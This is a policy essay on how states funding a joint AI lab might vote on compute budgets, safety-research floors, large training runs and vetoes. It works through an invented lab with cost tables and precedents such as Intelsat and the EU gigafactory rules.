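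A sensible rule would let the safety program carry over perhaps 10% of its floor, or 12 million hours, for up to a year. That would cover a delayed project without building up a large backlog of unused hours. The capabilities program should not be allowed to carry hours over, because saving 60 million hours one year would let it use 300 million the next, enough for a training run of about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 3.4 × 10^26.

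The lab could instead rent out the unused hours and give the money to the safety program. At $2.40 an hour, 30 million hours would bring in $72 million, more than the 75 missing researchers would cost. This helps only if the program is short of money rather than suitable candidates. The council would also have to forbid sales to the capabilities program and check that the outside customer wasn't training a dangerous model.

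### Three ways to share the price risk

States could pair the compute vote with a money cap, sign long-term contracts, or agree to vote again if the price reaches a set level. The table applies these options to the invented lab, with an expected price of $2.40 and a cap of $1.1 billion.

| Arrangement | Price rises 30% | Price falls 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute vote alone | $1,248 million for 400 million hours | $672 million for 400 million hours |
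| Money vote alone | $960 million for 308 million hours | $960 million for 571 million hours |
| Compute vote with a money cap | $1,100 million for 353 million hours | $672 million for 400 million hours |
| Contract signed at $2.40 | $960 million for 400 million hours | $960 million for 400 million hours |
| New vote after a 15% change | The council decides | The council decides |

Under the paired cap, the states pay for the first 15% of a price rise, and the lab loses compute hours if prices rise further. Parliaments would know their largest possible bill, which makes this the easiest arrangement to put into a national budget. The council has to decide in advance who loses the 47 million hours. If it doesn't, management could take them from safety. If it protects the safety floor, the reserve could cover 40 million and capabilities would lose the other 7 million.

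A long-term contract moves the risk to the provider, who charges for it. *Notes on Cloud computing principles* describes the price of a reservation as the demand-based price the provider expects, plus a premium for uncertainty. SemiAnalysis reports that AI labs commonly sign contracts for four or five years and 50 to 100 megawatts, so the invented lab's 60 megawatts would be an ordinary size. Customers typically pay about 25% in advance. At $2.40 for five years, the lab would commit to $4.8 billion and pay $1.2 billion of it up front. EuroHPC's guaranteed purchases of access time also last at least five years.

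A long contract can fix the price at the wrong moment. At the midpoints of SemiAnalysis' price ranges, a lab that signed for three years in early 2023 would have paid about $3.05 an hour, while new customers were paying $1.70 by October 2025. New generations of chips arrive every 18 to 24 months, according to *AI Token Futures Market*, so a five-year contract could also leave the lab with hardware two or three generations old. The lab could reduce both risks by renewing a fifth of its capacity each year. Abecassis and colleagues also object to long-term renting on political grounds, because it makes a group of states more dependent on foreign owners.

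Futures could eventually protect a budget without tying the lab to one provider, because they pay out when rents rise. CME Group (2026), which runs large derivatives exchanges, announced futures on H100 and B200 rents for 5 October 2026. Campbell's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that they would not have regulatory approval by then. Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026) reported that the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its questions by the end of October. Founders of a joint lab therefore shouldn't plan on having this option.

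A reopening price keeps the decision with the states, but they would need to agree on which price to watch. Between October 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis' composite index fell by about 1% while one-year contracts rose by 38%, so a trigger tied to the composite would not have gone off. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual H100 transactions was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The CFTC says most prices come from private deals between two parties, and asks whether providers could move an index by changing their advertised rates.

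The lab's own expected costs would be a better trigger for reopening the vote. Management could report each month what the rest of the year's hours will cost at its contract prices and latest quotes, and the vote would reopen if the total moved more than 15% from the council's estimate. Monthly reports would be frequent enough in most years, though one-year H100 rental prices rose by 15–20% in February 2026 alone. Once the vote reopened, the council might need weeks to agree, and members who had opposed a program would have a new chance to cut it. Until the council decided, the lab could keep working within its money cap, with the safety floor intact.

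## Which decisions should states keep, and which should managers make?

Dividing the lab's compute more finely gives the council more control but leaves researchers less room to change plans in response to results. Petropoulos and colleagues want the European lab to make big bets, and think it would be enough for about 10% of its programs to meet their goals. Such a lab has to move compute from the projects that fail to the one that works. Suppose the council of the invented lab gave ten capabilities projects 24 million GPU-hours each. A project with excellent early results could train a model using at most 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP before the next yearly vote, while the other nine kept 216 million hours.

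Petropoulos and colleagues base their answer on DARPA, the American defence research agency. The head of a new program defends the plan before experts for three months and then has wide freedom for five to seven years. Abecassis and colleagues, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint*, also want leaders to have operational autonomy, because seeking consensus has slowed some earlier multinational projects. But managers with that much freedom would also decide how much safety research the lab does and how large its next model is, and states may not want to leave those choices to them.

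### What existing designs reserve to states

Forethought's draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for nine kinds of major decision: the choice of company, deployment, the release of weights, enforcement, limits on the values trained into the project's models, commercial rights, the exclusion of would-be members, the standing of non-members and changes to the treaty. Every other decision needs a simple majority, and the United States would have 52% of the votes. Neither the yearly budget nor the size of the project's own training runs is on the list, so the United States could settle both alone. The other members might get a say on run size through the project's "responsible scaling policy", which also needs a supermajority, but the draft doesn't specify what the policy must contain.

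Intelsat, the satellite consortium that Forethought takes as its model, was stricter about money. Its founding treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), gave a committee of members the power to approve "budgets by major categories". This was one of 14 kinds of decision that the largest member could not make alone, because the votes in favour had to exceed its own vote by at least 12.5 percentage points. If a budget category for the first satellites went 60 days without approval, 8.5 points were enough. Voting on spending by category is a close precedent for voting on compute hours by program.

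The treaty also had something like a spending cap. Members planned to spend $200 million, and the committee could ask for more, but a special conference had to meet before the total could pass $300 million. No member had to pay its part of the increase. The others could pay it instead and gain voting shares.

In the European design, Petropoulos and colleagues give the states a board of political representatives. It appoints and can replace the lab's director, approves the lab's safety rules and decides on membership. It also approves "significant scaling and dissemination decisions" proposed by the Scaling and Deployment Board, a body of independent experts. A very large training run would presumably count as significant scaling, but the design sets no numerical threshold. Another expert body, the Mission Alignment Board, audits strategic matters. The lab's leadership decides how to divide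 compute, subject to the 25% minimum for foundational research.

The EU's law on AI gigafactories leaves managers even more room. Under Article 12b(18) of the Council of the European Union's regulation, the European Commission and the states that fund a gigafactory form a public body, which must give prior approval to three things:

- access agreements with entities from outside countries that might endanger the Union's interests or security;
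- major changes in the gigafactory's finances, legal structure or control, including moving critical assets out of the Union;
- a significant change in its strategic purpose.

The list does not include compute hours per program. A state that disliked a huge training run would also struggle to call it a change of purpose, because the regulation defines a gigafactory as a place to develop and run very large AI models.

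*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) comes closest to a vote on individual runs, but the voters are experts. It describes a project under the US government alone. Before each model's initial training, the technical team would have to convince a board of technical experts that the run was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve it. The board would vote again after initial training, before staff used the model, and whenever the model was to get access to more systems, data or compute.

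### Four ways to divide the decisions

In the invented lab, a council could choose among four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the council approves | What managers can change without a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Money only | A budget for the year | Everything the money buys |
| Money and a total ceiling | A budget, and at most 400 million GPU-hours | How to divide the hours |
| Hours per program | 240 million for capabilities, 120 million for safety, 40 million in reserve | The jobs within each program |
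| Mixed | A money cap, at least 120 million hours for safety, and any model above 10^26 FLOP | Everything else, including who gets the reserve of 40 million |

A money vote suits states that trust the director they appointed and worry more about delay than about what the lab might do. Managers can back a promising result the same day. They also can't blame the council for a failed project, as they could if the council had divided the compute hours. Because the council doesn't vote on programs, member states have fewer chances to steer work towards their own industries.

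A ceiling on total compute leaves managers most of that freedom but lets the states decide whether the lab grows. Even if chips get cheaper or a partner offers spare machines, the lab can't expand until the council agrees. Governments outside the project may also find a single total reassuring, because inspectors can check it against the site's electricity use and chip deliveries, which wouldn't show how the compute is divided among programs.

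By approving compute hours for each program, the states decide the balance between safety and capabilities themselves. Managers under pressure may sincerely believe, year after year, that it is the wrong time to slow down. A fixed allocation takes that choice away from them and lets the safety program hire and plan around a known amount of compute.

The mixed arrangement limits managers only on overspending, giving safety too little compute and building a much larger model, where their interests are most likely to differ from the states'. The council might vote only a few times a year, but it must enforce several rules instead of one. The safety floor also works only if the council counts all the lab's compute and checks what managers label as safety.

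Managers can't save up unused GPU-hours for an emergency later in the year. The lab could get around this by lending the reserve's chips to capabilities work in the first half of the year and taking the hours back in the second:

| | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 140 million hours | 100 million hours |
| Safety | 60 million hours | 60 million hours |
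| Reserve | None | 40 million hours |

The capabilities program still gets its 240 million hours, and the lab enters July with its whole reserve, equal to a fifth of the machine's remaining time. By October an unused reserve would be two-fifths of the remaining time, so if nothing urgent came up, managers would have to start giving it out well before December.

The three events below all begin on 1 July, when the lab has these hours left under each arrangement. The council meets every three months and needs about a month to arrange a special vote.

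### The safety team needs 60 million more hours

Safety researchers find a serious flaw in the lab's main model. To study it, they need 60 million compute hours more than the 60 million they have left.

| Arrangement | Who decides | How fast | What states learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money only | Managers | The same day | Perhaps nothing before the yearly accounts |
| Money and a total ceiling | Managers | The same day | That the lab's total has not changed |
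| Hours per program | The council | One to three months | Why safety needs the hours, before it gets them |
| Mixed | Managers | The same day | Which program gave up hours, if managers must report transfers |

The vote on hours per program should protect safety best, but it is also the slowest way to give safety more hours. If the council waited until its meeting on 1 October, the lab would have only about 100 million usable hours left in the year. Safety would need 90 million of them, its usual 30 million for the quarter plus the extra 60 million.

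A one-way rule for transfers would avoid most of this delay. Managers could move hours into safety at any time and tell the council within a week, but would need a vote to cut safety below its approved hours. The floor in the mixed arrangement already has this effect. Managers could give safety the whole reserve and take the other 20 million hours from capabilities.

The ceiling on total compute gives managers a reason to refuse emergency safety work, because they have to take the hours from other work. With only a money budget, they could rent 60 million extra hours for about €150 million without cutting capabilities work. The council could exempt emergency safety work from the ceiling, provided that it checked afterwards that the work really was for safety.

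Managers can also refuse requests for compute, as OpenAI's leaders did when its superalignment team asked for more GPUs. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting staff challenge such decisions through a procedure modelled on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the dispute, and the employee can appeal. In Hastings-Woodhouse's version, a representative could argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous. A joint lab could let its safety program appeal to a similar panel with the power to assign hours from the reserve. Otherwise the program would depend on managers for any compute above its floor.

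### A good result makes managers want a larger run

In January the council approved a yearly plan that included a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes 28 million GPU-hours. In July a new method does very well on small models, and managers want to train a model with three times as much compute, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The run would take 84 million GPU-hours, and the capabilities program has 100 million left.

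| Arrangement | Who decides | How fast | What states learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money only | Managers | The same day | Perhaps nothing until the model exists |
| Money and a total ceiling | Managers | The same day | Perhaps nothing until the model exists |
| Hours per program | Managers | The same day | How many hours capabilities has used, but not that most went into one model |
| Mixed | The council | About a month | The run's size, the evidence for it and the expected risks, before training |

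The council that approves compute hours for each program makes the most detailed decisions about compute but has no say in the larger run. Petropoulos and colleagues describe the same weakness in public institutions generally, where auditors can trace the money through every sub-project but nobody can explain why the larger program began.

Waiting a month for a vote would set the lab back less than it might seem, because the run would take about 140 days anyway on the half of the machine available for capabilities work, and the chips can do other work until it starts. The delay does more harm if the new method is likely to leak, or if several good results arrive in one year and each needs a vote. The council could hold fewer votes by approving a series of runs together, up to a stated size and as long as test results stay within agreed limits.

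The increase may also be larger than threefold. Some companies measure "effective compute", which counts a better method as additional compute. In 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's safety framework required new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If the new method makes each operation 1.5 times as effective, a run with three times the FLOP has 4.5 times the effective compute of a model of the planned size. That increase would require tests under Anthropic's rule as well as OpenAI's. So managers should have to report the expected gain from the method along with the number of FLOP.

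### A rival pulls ahead

A company outside the project releases a much stronger model. The lab's managers want to respond with a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and ask the council to vote within two weeks. The run would take 140 million hours, which is all that remains in the capabilities allocation and the reserve combined.

| Arrangement | Who decides | How fast | What states learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money only | Managers, unless they need a bigger budget | The same day | Whatever managers choose to tell them |
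| Money and a total ceiling | Managers, unless they need more than 400 million hours | The same day | Whatever managers choose to tell them |
| Hours per program | Managers start the run, but the council decides on the reserve | The same day for the first 100 million hours | That managers want the reserve, perhaps only once the run is well under way |
| Mixed | The council | Two weeks if it can meet, and no run until it does | The plan and the managers' case for speed |

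Under the first two arrangements, managers don't need the vote they asked for. Under hours per program, they need it only for the last 40 million hours, and they would benefit from asking late. They could start with the 100 million hours they have and come back when the run was 70% complete. By then the lab would have used computing time worth €250 million, and few governments would want to waste it by refusing the rest. A council that approves hours per program should therefore require managers to show, before a large run starts, that they already have enough hours to finish it.

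In the mixed arrangement, the council has to decide whether the hurry is justified. Safety's 60 million hours take up 30% of the machine, which leaves about 35,000 chips for the run. The run would take roughly 167 days on those chips, so waiting two weeks would delay the lab's response to its rival by about 8%. A run that started on 1 July would only just finish within the year. If it started two weeks later, the council would also have to promise the run about 11 million hours from the next year's allocation.

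One way to speed up a vote is to lower the approval threshold after a deadline, as Intelsat did after 60 days. That is too long to wait here. A shorter deadline would help, but lowering the threshold for a large run makes approval easiest in a race, when managers are most likely to accept risks they would otherwise avoid. Lower thresholds fit ordinary budget disputes better.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes another approach to urgent decisions, proposing a technical body that can act quickly but whose decisions any member of the executive council can veto. A joint lab could adapt this for the reserve by letting managers assign it at once and a majority of the council object within two weeks. A job on 25,000 chips would use 8.4 million of the reserve's 40 million chip-hours in that time, and the council could still save the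 rest.

The council could let a large run start provisionally while it deliberated. After two weeks on 35,000 chips, the run would have used about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, far below the level that needs a vote. If the council then refused, the lab would lose up to €29 million worth of computing. The larger problem is political, since stopping a run is harder than declining to start one. The council would probably do better to vote within two weeks and approve only the first 10^26 FLOP. The lab would reach that limit after about 84 days, and the council could decide on the rest after independent evaluators had tested the model.

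### Advice that does not come from the managers

In all three events, the council would hear about the problem from people who want a particular answer. Managers know whether the small-scale result is solid and how far ahead the rival is, but a minister's staff usually don't.

Petropoulos and colleagues would leave the decisions to politicians, with independent advisers who can see enough of the lab's work to judge it. They argue that AI is already political, and that a board of supposedly neutral experts would encourage governments to exert influence behind the scenes. Hastings-Woodhouse would have experts decide, because the board has to judge technical arguments about whether a model is safe. An expert board is easier to set up in a project with one government behind it. Nine states would probably quarrel over which experts to appoint, and a government that had to explain a dangerous model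 to its voters would want to have had a vote on that model.

A joint lab could let the states keep the vote but require a published expert opinion first, with a confidential annex where security requires it. Ministers could overrule the experts if they gave their reasons. CERN's review board similarly approves computing on the advice of its scrutiny group.

In the European design, the director of research appoints the panels that assess individual programs, so the council shouldn't rely on those panels alone when it disagrees with management. The Scaling and Deployment Board is a safer source of advice because the states appoint it and the lab's director has no authority over it.

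Advisers also need some compute of their own. They could check the new method in the second event by repeating the experiment with 1% of the proposed run's FLOP. This would take 840,000 GPU-hours, or 17 hours on the whole machine, and cost about €2 million. A staff of 20 at the European plan's €500,000 each would cost another €10 million a year. The invented lab's computing costs about €1 billion a year, so the advice would add a little over 1% to that. Small states could share this staff instead of each trying to recruit its own.

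None of this would help the council much in judging the rival's progress. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate division to follow competitors' progress and prepare for diplomatic crises. If the states' intelligence agencies and AI institutes reported on competitors directly to the council, managers would find it harder to exaggerate a threat to get a run approved. But the members would have to agree to share what they know, which may be the hardest part.

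### Who holds the veto?

If a decision needs k votes out of n, its opponents can block it with n − k + 1. A two-thirds rule with 100 votes requires 67, so 34 votes are a veto. Whether one state has that many depends on how the founders distribute the votes. As an example, let one of the invented lab's nine members pay 40% of the budget and the other eight 7.5% each:

| Voting rule | Can the largest payer block a decision alone? | How many of the other eight can block it together? |
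|---|---|---|
| One vote per state, two-thirds needed | No | Four |
| Votes by contribution, simple majority | No | Seven |
| Votes by contribution, two-thirds needed | Yes | Five |
| Two-thirds of contributions and two-thirds of states | Yes | Four |

Smaller members have the least power when votes are weighted by contribution and a simple majority decides, because the largest contributor needs only two of them to win a vote. The double requirement in the last row protects smaller members but also makes decisions easiest to block. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest a similar rule for strategic decisions, which would need a supermajority of all full members and a supermajority of the founders.

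Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) shows how such rules worked for a dominant state. The United States began with about 60% of Intelsat's votes and had a guaranteed veto. For important decisions it needed another 12.5 points, some of which had to come from Europeans because Canada, Australia and Japan held only 8.5% between them. After 60 days, those three countries' votes were enough to pass a budget with the United States, so Europe could delay a budget but not block it. In practice, the committee took most decisions unanimously.

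If Forethought's AGI project used Intelsat's rule, its smaller members would be less able to block decisions than under a two-thirds rule. If the eight other founders split their 15% equally, the United States would need seven of them to pass a major decision, or five after 60 days, compared with all eight under a two-thirds rule. The United States would keep its veto under either rule.

The gigafactory rules give large payers a veto too. Decisions listed in Article 12b(18), such as a change of ownership, need 75% of all votes, and each state's votes depend on how much it has committed to the site. If the Union holds half of the total, as it does for other gigafactory decisions, and two states share the rest 60:40, the states have 30% and 20%. The Union can then approve a change of ownership with the larger contributor, but not with only the smaller one. Absent members also count against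 a proposal, which would seriously hinder an urgent vote in August.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper about building international rules into AI chips, explains that a major state might insist on a veto because the others could otherwise combine against it, for example to make it share its technology. But it adds that a supermajority able to overrule any single state could prevent one country from becoming too dominant. States might accept that arrangement if none of them could tell in advance who would be outvoted.

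A joint lab can use different voting rules for different decisions. It could weight votes by contribution when it sets the money cap, since the largest payers bear most of the cost. One vote per state makes more sense for approving a very large training run, because a dangerous model could harm a small contributor as much as a large one. The largest payer might refuse to join on those terms, and then the founders would probably have to accept a double majority.

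A veto also leaves the default in place, so the agreement should specify the default for every vote. If the members can't agree on a new safety floor, the old one should continue. Otherwise, a state could remove the floor by blocking its renewal. If they can't agree on a large run, it shouldn't start. A deadlock over money is more difficult, because a lab without a budget would lose its staff. Continuing last year's money cap would keep the lab open while the members argued.

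Founders can change the balance of votes later. Intelsat's permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the vote at 40%. If decisions need two-thirds of the votes, a 40% cap would still let the largest payer block them alone. To prevent this, the founders would have to limit every member to a third of the votes.
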